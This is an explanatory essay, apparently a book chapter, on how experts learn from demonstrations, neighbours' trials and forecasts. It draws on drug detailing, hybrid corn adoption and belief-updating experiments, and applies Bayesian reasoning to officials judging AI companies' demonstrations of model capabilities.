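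Doctors also learn from their patients, and this seems to influence them more than promotion does once a patient is settled on a drug. In Kellogg Insight's *The Devil Is in the Detailing*, the marketing researcher Krishnamurthi says that a patient's prescription history probably has the greatest influence on treatment of chronic conditions such as diabetes, while doctors have more freedom to try a new drug for an acute infection. Staying with a drug that works is sensible, but it can also be habit, and prescription records look the same either way. Promotion probably has the most influence when a drug is new and the doctor has not yet seen how patients respond to it. A free sample then helps the company by making the doctor's first experience one with a drug the company chose.

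Restrictions have a drawback if new drugs are better than old ones. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a review of earlier research, reports that doctors in places that restricted representatives' visits or marketing adopted new medicines more slowly and used them less. In an editorial quoted by Psychiatric News (2017), DeJong and Dudley discussed Larkin and colleagues' study and warned that restricting representatives without replacing the education they provide has risks. But slow adoption is an advantage when a new drug is no better than a cheaper one, or turns out to be dangerous.

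### Opioids

Doctors would have done better to be slower to be persuaded by Purdue Pharma's marketing of opioid painkillers. Staiger linked Purdue's records of its visits to doctors in Massachusetts with the doctors' Medicare claims from 2006 to 2018. Heavy exposure to the company's representatives increased prescriptions of Purdue's opioids by 11% and patients' overall opioid use by 4%. Falls and fractures rose by 22%. The harm was concentrated among patients whose doctors had received an intermediate number of visits, and among patients for whom an opioid was probably a borderline choice.

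Purdue did not choose doctors at random, and it may have sent more representatives to those who were about to prescribe more anyway. The pattern of harm is still plausible, because a visit is unlikely to change the treatment of someone who clearly needs a strong painkiller or clearly doesn't. Most of the patients it affects will be borderline cases, for whom the benefit is smallest.

Visits have also improved opioid prescribing. Rome and colleagues include a randomised trial with 53 primary care doctors in Boston, in which an expert on opioids met each doctor once and a nurse helped to monitor patients. Prescribing in line with guidelines rose by 29.1 points compared with doctors who had only an electronic register of their patients, though early refills did not fall. The nurse may have caused much of the improvement. But the expert in Boston and the representatives in Massachusetts both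 discussed prescribing with doctors in person, and the doctors moved in the direction their visitors wanted. If a skilled visitor can persuade doctors about as easily when the message is wrong as when it is right, the fact that a visit persuaded them has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes it almost no evidence about whether the message was true.

We also don't usually know whether the doctors' beliefs changed. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a systematic review, found eight studies of visits by drug representatives. All eight measured prescribing, and only one also measured what doctors knew. Rome and colleagues excluded studies that reported only prescribers' perceptions. That is sensible if the aim is better treatment, but it leaves little evidence on whether seeing a drug work changes an expert's mind.

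### When the seller demonstrates an AI system

AI companies already brief governments, and a company's demonstration to an official can include most elements of a detailing visit. Suppose an official watches the company's model find a flaw in her department's software. The company then gives her three months of free access, and a friendly engineer calls to ask how she is getting on. Her staff can check the flaw, so it is real evidence about the model. The free access and the engineer's attention are not evidence about the model, but they may influence whether she signs a contract as much as the flaw does.

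She can improve on the doctor's office trial with fairly little effort. Before the trial starts, she could choose the programs to scan and have her staff run their existing tools on the same code. Someone who does not know which tool reported which flaw could then judge how serious the flaws are. Without this comparison, she may be impressed by a result that her old tools would also have produced. Stenberg could rule this out for curl because his team already ran such tools. She should also record the failures, since the engineer has little reason to ask about them.

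Promotion can influence experts even when they know the company has something to sell. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* (Bhadraj and Mangalasserri, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,311 US cancer specialists in which the framing of promotional material continued to influence them despite disclosures. An AI company's interests are also harder to correct for than a drug company's. A drug representative wants the doctor to think a product is safe and effective. An AI company that demonstrates a dangerous ability may be giving an honest warning, advertising how powerful its model is, or building support for rules that would burden its competitors. It may be doing all three, so an official can't assume that the truth is less alarming than what she saw.

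If she refused to meet the company, she might also learn about a new ability later, because its staff can use their newest model before anyone else. Doctors similarly adopt new medicines later where hospitals keep representatives out. An independent tester could give the same demonstration without an interest in selling the model, as Avorn and Soumerai's pharmacists did for prescribing. But in the British antidepressant trial, visits from independent pharmacists achieved no more than guidelines sent by post, so it would be worth checking whether a written report of the test would work as well.

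## When does someone else's trial count as evidence?

In the summer of 1941, graduate student Neal Gross interviewed 259 farmers in two small Iowa communities about hybrid corn, which had higher yields but required farmers to buy new seed every year. He asked them when they had started planting it, how much they had planted and where they had learned about it. Gross and his professor, Bryce Ryan, published the results in 1943. According to Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), their study has influenced research on how innovations spread more than any other.

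All but two of the farmers adopted the seed between 1928, when it reached Iowa farmers, and 1941. In a later bulletin, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross note that some farmers were using it at least ten years before others. The late adopters had plenty of time to watch other people's trials. Farmers typically first heard of the seed from a salesman, but neighbours most often persuaded them to use it. Salesmen mattered more to the early adopters, who had few neighbours' crops to look at.

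Farmers also wanted a trial of their own, and a neighbour's success seems to have persuaded most of them only to risk a few acres. Bohlen and Beal (1957), in *The Diffusion Process*, report that the average person tried hybrid seed about five years after hearing of it, and that first plantings averaged six acres. Rogers adds that farmers in the two communities usually took another three or four years to plant all their corn with it, and puts the whole process at about nine years. *How Farm People Accept New Ideas* gives seven years for Iowa. None of these figures is exact, because the farmers were recalling events from up to 13 years earlier.

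### Were the farmers too slow?

*The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers’ Adoption* (Sutch 2011) used field tests from 1926 to 1933 and found that hybrid corn yielded an average of only 9% more than the old varieties, compared with the 20% or so that Rogers reports. For a typical Iowa farmer, that meant less than four extra bushels an acre. Hybrid seed cost about $2 an acre, and corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932, so he needed more than six extra bushels to cover the cost. At those prices, a farmer who believed everything his neighbour told him about yields could still have been right to wait, so the nine-year wait may not have been stubbornness.

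In 1936 a severe drought ruined much of the crop, and in many parts of Iowa hybrid corn yielded about twice as much as other corn on the same farm. Most farmers testing hybrid corn had planted only a small area of it, but they could see the difference. Sutch argues that the drought persuaded many of them to switch. The drought can't explain every adoption, because about 40% of the farmers in Ryan and Gross's communities had already adopted hybrid corn by 1936. Sutch credits much of the early adoption to promotion by seed companies and the US Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the largest of those companies.

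Wallace's company also arranged some of the neighbours' trials. Its salesmen offered a farmer free seed for half his land, in return for half of any extra crop, and usually made the offer to only one farmer on each lane. The others on the lane would then see both crops growing. When a farmer told Gross that a neighbour had convinced him, a salesman may have arranged that neighbour's trial. The crop was still real evidence, even though the company had chosen who would grow it.

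### What makes an innovation spread?

Rogers lists five attributes that affect how quickly people adopt an innovation. The table defines each one and applies it to hybrid corn and to tetracycline, an antibiotic that went on sale in 1953. The tetracycline entries follow *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001).

| Attribute | Meaning | Hybrid corn | Tetracycline |
|---|---|---|---|
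| Relative advantage | How much better it is than what people already use | Modest in normal years, large in a drought | Fewer side effects than similar antibiotics, at the same price |
| Compatibility | How well it fits people's values, habits and needs | Poor for farmers who took pride in selecting their own seed | Good, as doctors were already enthusiastic about antibiotics |
| Complexity | How hard it is to understand and use | Easy to plant, but the genetics were hard to follow | Low, as it closely resembled drugs they already used |
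| Trialability | How easily people can try it on a small scale | High: a few acres | High: one patient with a short illness |
| Observability | How easily others can see the results | High, though one good harvest might be a fluke | High for the doctor, who soon saw whether the patient recovered |

Bohlen and Beal give two examples of why being able to try something on a small scale first might matter. One farmer tested a new weedkiller by buying a 69-cent can and using it on his wife's flower garden. A farmer converting his barn to a new milking system can't test it that way, because he can't afford to change back once he has installed it. He has to think harder beforehand, and other people's experience is the best evidence he can get.

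Tornatzky and Klein (1982) reviewed 75 articles on the attributes of innovations and combined their results statistically. Relative advantage, compatibility and complexity had the most consistent relationships with adoption. Trialability and observability were not among the top three, although they should be among the best predictors of adoption if seeing and trying are what persuade people.

This counts against a simple version of the claim about demonstrations, but it doesn't show that trials are unimportant. An easy trial helps people find out whether an innovation works, so it should lead them to adopt good innovations and reject bad ones. Across a mixture of good and bad innovations, the two effects could cancel out. That explanation is less convincing if researchers mostly studied good innovations, and Rogers thought the field was too inclined to assume that innovations are beneficial.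 A trial may also persuade people by showing them an innovation's relative advantage. In a survey, perceived advantage would then predict adoption, even if people learned about the advantage from a trial.

### Tetracycline in four towns

In 1954 the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel began a study of how tetracycline spread among doctors in four Illinois towns. They interviewed 228 doctors, asking who they discussed medicine with, who they went to for advice and who their friends were. For 125 of the doctors, they also searched pharmacies' records to see when each first prescribed the drug. Many doctors remembered starting earlier than the records showed, but the researchers had sampled only a tenth of the prescriptions, so they could have missed the first ones.

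By the eighth month, nearly all the doctors named as friends by at least three colleagues had prescribed tetracycline, and adoption among the others then rose quickly. Rogers concludes that journals and sales representatives made doctors aware of the drug, but that colleagues' experience convinced them. This would match what the Iowa farmers said about salesmen and neighbours.

Van den Bulte and Lilien were not persuaded, because the original researchers had left marketing out of their analysis. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, as well as visits and advertisements. Of the Illinois doctors, 38% named sales representatives as their strongest influence and 20% named colleagues. But colleagues were the most common last source of information before adopting the drug, named by 28% of doctors, while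 5% named representatives. These answers are consistent with doctors hearing about the drug from a representative and then checking with a colleague, but they don't show whether the colleague's answer made any difference.

Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalysed the records of 121 doctors over 17 months. When they included a measure of marketing, based on the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines, Lederle's advertising predicted adoption. The influence of colleagues was not statistically significant on any of their four measures, and on two of them the estimate was negative. Without the marketing measure, the odds that a doctor would start prescribing the drug in a given month were two to three times as high if all his contacts had adopted it as if none had.

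The advertising figure was the same for every doctor in a given month, and it rose over the same period as the number of doctors who had adopted the drug. Their effects are therefore hard to separate, and the figure could also reflect other things that changed over time. Comparing doctors within the same month is more informative because they all faced the same campaign. Van den Bulte and Lilien note that, in their analysis and two earlier ones, this comparison showed that doctors with more colleagues already using the drug were not significantly more likely to start. The reanalysis removes most of the evidence that colleagues persuaded each other, but it included too few doctors to rule out a modest effect.

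Tetracycline may also be a poor test of whether people learn from each other. It was a small improvement on familiar drugs, and a doctor could prescribe it once and see what happened, so he needed his colleagues' experience less than a farmer would before converting a barn.

### Umbrellas in the rain

When friends or neighbours change their behaviour at about the same time, researchers have difficulty telling whether one influenced the other. Both may have met the same salesman or lived through the same drought. The sociologist Max Weber gave the example of people in a street who all put up umbrellas when a shower starts, reacting to the rain and not to each other. People may also have become friends because they were already alike, and would have made the same choice if they had never met.

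An S-shaped adoption curve doesn't show that a practice spread from person to person, though people often take it as a sign of that. Adoption of hybrid corn followed this curve: it was slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few farmers were left to adopt it. But the same curve can appear when nobody talks to anyone. Suppose the price of a product falls steadily, and each person buys when it drops below what they are willing to pay. If a few people will pay a lot, most a middling amount and a few very little, sales will also start slowly, speed up and then slow down.

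A randomised trial, like the one of field days in Odisha, separates the effect of seeing someone else's trial from outside influences such as marketing. Without one, researchers have to measure those influences and allow for them. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011) did this for a more recent product and still found that people influenced their contacts. Heavy users had more influence, as we would expect if people were learning from each other's trials, since heavy users have more results to report. Van den Bulte had also worked on the tetracycline reanalysis, so he was unlikely to be biased towards finding that colleagues matter.

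Shared exposure is a problem for anyone who relies on other people's opinions. If five colleagues recommend a drug to a doctor, the doctor has five sets of results if each colleague tried it on their own patients, but only one opinion if they are all repeating what the same sales representative told them. An official whose colleagues have all become worried about AI should likewise ask whether they ran separate tests or all watched the same demonstration.

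### Results from different soil

Even a careful, independent trial may be little use to someone in different circumstances. The economist Zvi Griliches, who studied the spread of hybrid corn across the United States, thought the official field tests left it unclear what a farmer could expect on his own land. In his doctoral thesis, which Sutch quotes, he noted that corn in the Iowa tests yielded about 80 bushels an acre when the state average was around 40. In North Carolina, the tests averaged over 100 bushels and the state only about 30. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he attributed regional differences in the use of hybrid corn to differences in how profitable it was.

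Kaivan Munshi (2004), in *Social Learning in a Heterogeneous Population*, tested whether farmers take such differences into account. He compared Indian wheat and rice farmers deciding whether to grow new high-yielding varieties during the Green Revolution. Conditions varied more in the rice-growing areas, and the new rice was more sensitive to features of a farm that neighbours could not easily observe, so a neighbour's good harvest was better evidence about wheat than about rice. Wheat growers responded strongly to their neighbours' results, while rice growers relied less on them and experimented more on their own land.

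The comparison also helps test whether neighbours act alike only because they face the same conditions, like the people in Weber's example who open their umbrellas when it rains. Rice growers share weather and seed sellers with their neighbours just as wheat growers do, so if shared conditions were the whole explanation, we would expect neighbours to act alike with both crops. The comparison is not conclusive, because the two crops grow largely in different regions, which differ in other ways.

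Someone who ignores a neighbour's success may also know something that an outside observer does not. Hybrid maize greatly increases average profits in Kenya, yet many farmers there don't grow it. In *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, Tavneet Suri (2011) used records of farmers who switched between hybrid and traditional maize to estimate how much different farmers would gain from hybrids. Some gained a moderate amount and grew hybrids regularly. Others gained almost nothing and switched back and forth. The farmers who could have increased their yields the most did not use hybrids, apparently because poor roads and distant suppliers made the seed and fertiliser too expensive. These gains are estimates from a statistical model, but they suggest that most of the farmers were making sensible decisions. Telling them about the average profit, or showing them a thriving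 field near a good road, would not have given them a reason to change.

### From mathematics to virology

A virologist who hears that AI has solved a famous mathematical problem is in much the same position as the rice grower. Claude could try many approaches to Knuth's problem quickly, and Knuth could check the answer. A laboratory experiment may take weeks, depends on manual skill and can fail for reasons that nobody wrote down. A model that excels at mathematics might be little help with such work, so the virologist can believe the news and barely revise her view of what AI can do in her own field.

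Someone else's trial counts as evidence about an expert's own work when the two tasks are difficult for the same reasons, whether or not they belong to the same subject. In Active Site's trial, for example, models that did well on written biology tests gave beginners little help in the laboratory. A computational biologist may therefore learn more from a demonstration in software than from one at a laboratory bench. An expert who watches AI attempt a task from her own work has less need to guess how well the result applies to that work, which is one good reason for demonstrations in her field to be more persuasive.

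The virologist would still be wrong to ignore AI's results in mathematics entirely. A farmer can't judge rice by a new wheat variety, but the same AI model may write proofs, find software flaws and answer questions about viruses, and whatever made it better at one may have made it better at the others. Experts can also be wrong about which differences matter. An Iowa farmer in 1926 could reasonably say that a test across the state didn't apply to his soil. By 1940 the state's tests had produced 166 comparisons across twelve districts, in good years and bad, and hybrids had yielded more in all but a few. Different soil was by then a poor reason to doubt the yields, although the seed might still have cost too much.

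AI's success in many different fields should be stronger evidence than repeated success in one. A virologist who has seen AI do well in several fields needs a specific reason to expect it to fail in hers. If her reason is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, another mathematical proof wouldn't test it, but a trial like Active Site's would.

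## Is it reasonable to trust a trial over a forecast, or is it a bias?

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI model can reliably find serious flaws in her department's software. A campaign group that worries about AI warns her that it can, and she barely changes her mind. Then she picks a program herself, watches the model find a serious flaw in it, and decides that the claim is probably true. She may be weighing the evidence correctly, or she may be giving too much weight to what she saw herself. That depends on how much the warning and the trial should each have changed her mind.

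### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 10% chance means odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1/9. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

Suppose the campaign group would issue its warning with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.7 if the claim were false, because the group worries about AI either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 9/7, so her odds should become 1/9 × 9/7 = 1/7. As a probability, that is 1/7 ÷ 8/7 = 1/8, or 12.5%.

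Now suppose the model would find a serious flaw in the program she picked with probability 0.8 if the claim were true, and with probability 0.05, by luck, if it were false. If it finds one, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16. Starting again from 10%, her odds become 1/9 × 16 = 16/9, which is a probability of 16/25, or 64%.

She should therefore raise her estimate by 2.5 percentage points after the warning and by 54 points after the trial. It would take about eleven such warnings, from groups that had reached their views independently, to justify the same change as one successful trial. If the model had failed, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, and her estimate should have fallen to 2.3%.

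These probabilities are invented, and the answer depends on them, especially the 0.05 chance that a poor model would find the flaw. An official who knows the program can tell that the flaw was hard to find. Someone who doesn't know the program might have to put that chance at 40%. The likelihood ratio would then be only 2, and the estimate would rise to 18%. Experts therefore have good reason to learn more from demonstrations in their own field.

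The warning is weak evidence because the group would probably have issued it even if it were false. A forecaster who gave warnings with probability 0.8 when they were true and 0.05 when they were false would deserve as much trust as the trial. Forecasters predicted most AI benchmark scores for 2025 quite well, so an official who treats every forecast like the campaign group's warning is mistaken.

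### The best of 20 attempts

Suppose a presenter from the AI company runs the model on 20 different programs and shows her the best result, instead of letting her pick the program. She sees the model find a serious flaw, just as before, but learns only that at least one of the 20 attempts succeeded.

If the claim is true, each attempt fails with probability 0.2. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.2²⁰, which is practically zero, so at least one success is almost certain. If the claim is false, each attempt fails with probability 0.95, so all 20 fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and the chance of at least one success is 0.64. The likelihood ratio for at least one success is 1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56. Her odds become 1/9 × 1.56 = 0.173, and her estimate should be 0.173 ÷ 1.173, or about 15%.

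| Independent attempts behind the one she sees | Chance of a success to show if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate should become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 9.8 | 52% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 11% |

She usually won't know how many attempts there were, but even a modest suspicion that she is seeing the best of many should make her raise her estimate less. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that she is watching the best of 20 attempts, and otherwise the only attempt, her estimate should rise to about 45% instead of 64%. If she thinks the chance is one in two, it should rise to only 22%.

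The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model tried the same program 20 times and tended to fail for the same reason each time, the extra attempts would add less chance of a lucky success, so a success would be better evidence. A selected success also shows that the model can find a flaw in at least one program in 20 attempts, which may be all an attacker needs.

People often fail to allow for results they have not seen. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the other numbers that fitted their guess, but not all those that contradicted it. Participants had passed a quiz on this rule, so they could have allowed for the missing numbers, but many averaged only the numbers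 on the screen. Of those who answered consistently, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely.

Reminding people to think about the numbers they could not see reduced this neglect by about half. Enke concludes that many people had not thought of the missing numbers at all. In our example, an official who makes this mistake ends up at 64% when she should be at 15%. Asking how many attempts there were might be enough to prevent it.

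### What can an interested source credibly say?

The campaign group's warning is what economists call cheap talk, because the group loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a well-informed speaker and a listener want different things, the speaker can usually give only a rough indication of what they know, even if both are perfectly rational.

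In a standard example, a danger has a true size anywhere from 0 to 100, with every size equally likely. The group knows the size. The official wants her response to match it, but the group wants a response 10 points stronger. If she believed exact figures, the group would add 10 to each one, so she can't take them at face value. The group can still credibly tell her whether the danger is above or below 30, and she would then respond with the middle of that range, 15 or 65. The group has no reason to lie, because it prefers 15 when the danger is below 30 and 65 when it is above. At exactly 30, it wants a response of 40, which is equally far from both.

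A speaker can convey more to a listener whose aims are closer to their own. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that the speaker can reveal everything if the two want exactly the same thing, but can convey nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed. The official is therefore right to discount warnings from campaigners and reassurances from companies when she can't check them. She should pay more attention when they don't say what she expects. In our example, the group stays silent with probability 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, so its silence should lower her estimate from 10% to 3.6%, a larger change than its warning would justify.

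Demonstrations are closer to what economists call verifiable disclosure. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes models, published by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. If three AI companies had models that succeed on 90%, 50% and 10% of tasks, and each could prove its figure, the best company would publish. Buyers would then know that a silent company had a rate of 50% or 10%, so the company with 50% would also publish to avoid being mistaken for the worst. Buyers could then infer the last company's 10% rate from its silence.

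*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a company that shows investors an "impressive demonstration of its new technology". In these models, if a presenter could easily produce a record of every attempt but doesn't, the official should assume that the record is bad. However, in an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information disclosed it only when it was favourable, and many recipients were not sceptical enough when nothing was disclosed unless they had repeated feedback. Officials who see a few demonstrations a year, and may never learn what the presenter left out, get little feedback of this kind.

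A presenter who hides nothing can still influence the audience by choosing the test. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can choose any investigation but must report the result honestly. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. It incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants. Half of those are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

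The judge knows what the prosecutor is doing and reasons correctly. But she gains nothing from the investigation, because she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, as she would by acquitting everyone. A company could use the same strategy on our official if she will act once her estimate reaches 50%. The test that best serves the company would always succeed if the claim were true and would succeed one time in nine if it were false. The official would then act with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20%, compared with 10% after a perfect test.

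A company can do only so much to persuade a rational expert. Her possible estimates of the technology after a test, weighted by how likely they are, must average to her estimate before it, so a test that can raise her estimate must also be able to lower it. If every demonstration she sees makes her more confident, either the technology keeps beating her expectations or she is not allowing for how presenters choose what to show.

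The experimental evidence does not clearly show that the audience should always choose the task. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020), one player had two scores, each from 1 to 9, and wanted a second player to accept him whatever they were. The second player wanted to accept only if the scores added up to at least 11, but could see only one of them. When the first player chose which score to reveal, he typically revealed the higher one and exaggerated the lower. When the second player chose, she was less likely to see the higher score, and she earned about the same either way. But she always knew that she was seeing one of two scores, while an official who watches the best of 20 attempts may not know about the other 19.

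### Do people trust their own discoveries too much?

So far, the official has had good reasons to prefer the trial. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, removed most of those reasons and found that people still preferred their own evidence. Participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red and earned more for better guesses. They could use two sets of random draws. They made one set themselves, and either they or a partner made the other. A draw is equally informative whoever makes it, and the partners had no reason to mislead each other.

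The first experiment had 500 participants in Chennai, India. Their guesses responded 54% less to their partner's draws than to their own when they had to learn about the partner's draws through conversation, and 87% less when the experimenter told them exactly what the partner had drawn. In a second experiment, with 292 people, participants responded 41% less to their partner's draws even when they sat beside the partner and watched the balls come out. In a larger online experiment, with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States, the gap was only 17%. Of these participants, 77% said they had treated both sets of draws the same, but they too responded less to their partner's.

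The main error was giving too little weight to other people's evidence. In Chennai, people gave their own first set of draws roughly the correct weight under Bayes' rule. To measure this, Conlon and colleagues used a version of the rule that raises the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence to a power, which is its weight. A weight of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a weight of 0 means ignoring the evidence. Suppose a colleague of our official runs a trial as good as hers, with a likelihood ratio of 16, and she gives it half weight. She then multiplies her odds by the square root of 16, which is 4. Her odds become 4/9 and her estimate rises to 31%, when it should rise to 64%.

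Taking part in producing the evidence seems to matter. When online participants had to click a button to produce their own draws, they responded 17% to 19% less to their partner's draws than to their own. When both sets appeared on the screen automatically, the gap was 4%, which could easily have been chance. This bias would therefore favour hands-on trials over watched demonstrations. Participants discounted the draws they watched their partners make, and someone watching a presenter use an AI model is in much the same position.

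The discount also depends on whose evidence it is. *Learning in the Household* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2021) reports earlier experiments with married couples, in which husbands responded less than half as much to information their wives had discovered as to information they had discovered themselves. Wives responded equally to their own information and their husbands'. When paired with strangers, both men and women discounted the other person's information.

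Those draws had no immediate consequences for the people who made them. Other experiments, including one by Uri Simonsohn and co-authors in 2008, found that people also react more strongly to events that affect them personally than to events they only observe. An official might therefore learn more from a cyberattack on her own department than from an identical attack elsewhere, even if both are equally good evidence about her risk.

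People discount advice in a similar way. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's estimates and let them revise their own. People generally gave their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggest this happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. That could make some discounting sensible, but it is not a good reason to ignore an adviser who is usually right. Advisers also lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one, which could hurt forecasters who make one memorable mistake.

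Other biases would make the official trust the trial too little. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets revise their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence. If this pattern applies to our official, her estimate will be above 12.5% after the warning and below 64% after the trial. The difference between her two reactions would then be smaller than it would be under Bayes' rule.

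Her error may also depend on whether she is judging the present or predicting the future. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave participants the same information and asked some questions about the present and others about future outcomes. Participants reacted too little to the information when judging the present and too much when revising forecasts. After watching the model find a flaw, the official might therefore underestimate what it can do today and still exaggerate what the result implies about next year.

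### Events too rare to see

For catastrophic risks, trusting experience can make people complacent. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared two ways of learning about a gamble in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Some participants read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. Others pressed buttons to sample the payoffs for as long as they liked before making a choice that counted. People who read the probabilities chose as if they gave rare outcomes too much weight, while people who sampled chose as if they gave them too little. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

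Much of the bias comes from small samples. If an AI system does something dangerous in 1% of sessions, an official who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. Her 20 safe sessions favour "it never happens" over "it happens 1% of the time" by a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.2. They should hardly reassure her, but if she relies on experience, she may conclude that the danger doesn't exist.

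Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig (2018) confirmed the gap in a meta-analysis of more than 6,000 participants and found that small samples were its largest cause. Some of the gap remained even when sampling error was almost absent. Its size also depended on the kind of choice people faced, so we could not apply a fixed correction to officials.

A forecast can give the probability of an event that nobody in the room has ever seen, while even an honest series of trials may not. A presenter can deliberately show a rare failure, but an official who watches only that session still has to rely on someone else's figure for how often it happens.

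### Does vividness persuade?

Demonstrations might also persuade because they are vivid. The official sees a real screen and a real flaw, while a forecast is a number in a document. The evidence for this explanation has long been weak. *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, a 1982 review by Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson, found that in most experiments concrete language, pictures and video persuaded people no more than duller presentations of the same information. Stories about individual cases did often influence people more than statistics, but stories and statistics differ in more than vividness.

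More recent technology has not clearly changed this. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) tested four ways of presenting a foreign policy scenario: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long text without images, and a short text. The researchers expected the video to have the largest effects on people's emotions and policy preferences. Its effects were indistinguishable from those of the long text without images, and slightly weaker than those of the text with images. All three longer versions had larger effects than the short text on both emotions and policy preferences. People may have responded to the extra detail, or to spending longer on the subject.

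Personal stories had larger effects, though not consistently on policy. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about how an event would affect their own lives. Participants describe their circumstances, the AI writes an opening, and they continue the story for six or seven minutes while the AI suggests phrases. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about a long wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding, and another, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Comparison groups either read an expert-written story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

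| Effect of writing a personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy, compared with reading the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

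An effect of 0.36 standard deviations would put the average story-writer above about 64% of the people who read the expert's story. Both risks came to feel closer by nearly the same amount, but support for policy rose much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had more settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In that experiment, the stories barely changed the policy views of the half of participants who rated their familiarity with the subject above 2 on a seven-point scale. Probably few of them were experts, but if experts respond in the same way, vividness is a poor explanation of why they change their minds about their own field.

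The stories also contained some information. About a third of the favourable comments in the satellite experiment were about learning how much people rely on satellites, for example to pay by card. Someone who learns this has a good reason to care more about satellite security. Other details made the stories less believable. Some participants rejected the 14-month wait for a specialist, and one called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The researchers asked about support for policy immediately after the writing and did not ask how likely people thought the events were, so we don't know whether the stories changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

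### Evidence or bias?

To find out why a demonstration persuaded our official, a researcher could change one feature of it at a time.

| Change | If she is weighing the evidence | If she overweights her own discoveries | If vividness persuades her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted colleague runs the same test and sends her the full record | Same update | Smaller update | Smaller update |
| She operates the model herself instead of watching the same test | No difference | Larger update | Little difference |
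| A forecaster whose warnings are as reliable as the test makes the same claim | Same update | Smaller update | Smaller update |
| She sees a realistic film of a success that she knows is invented | No update | No update | Large update |

Nobody has run this experiment with officials, but some of the evidence from AI and farming is relevant. The specialists who lowered their forecasts after Active Site's trial had only read its results, and Knuth had not seen Claude work on his problem. They changed their minds without watching a vivid demonstration or making the discovery themselves. India's wheat growers learned more from their neighbours than its rice growers did, and had better reason to.

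But Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people discount advice, which may explain why participants in the persuasion tournament hardly changed their minds after learning how much other capable people disagreed with them. The Bangladeshi farmers who adopted an unsuitable seed after one good harvest also seem to have trusted their own trials too much.

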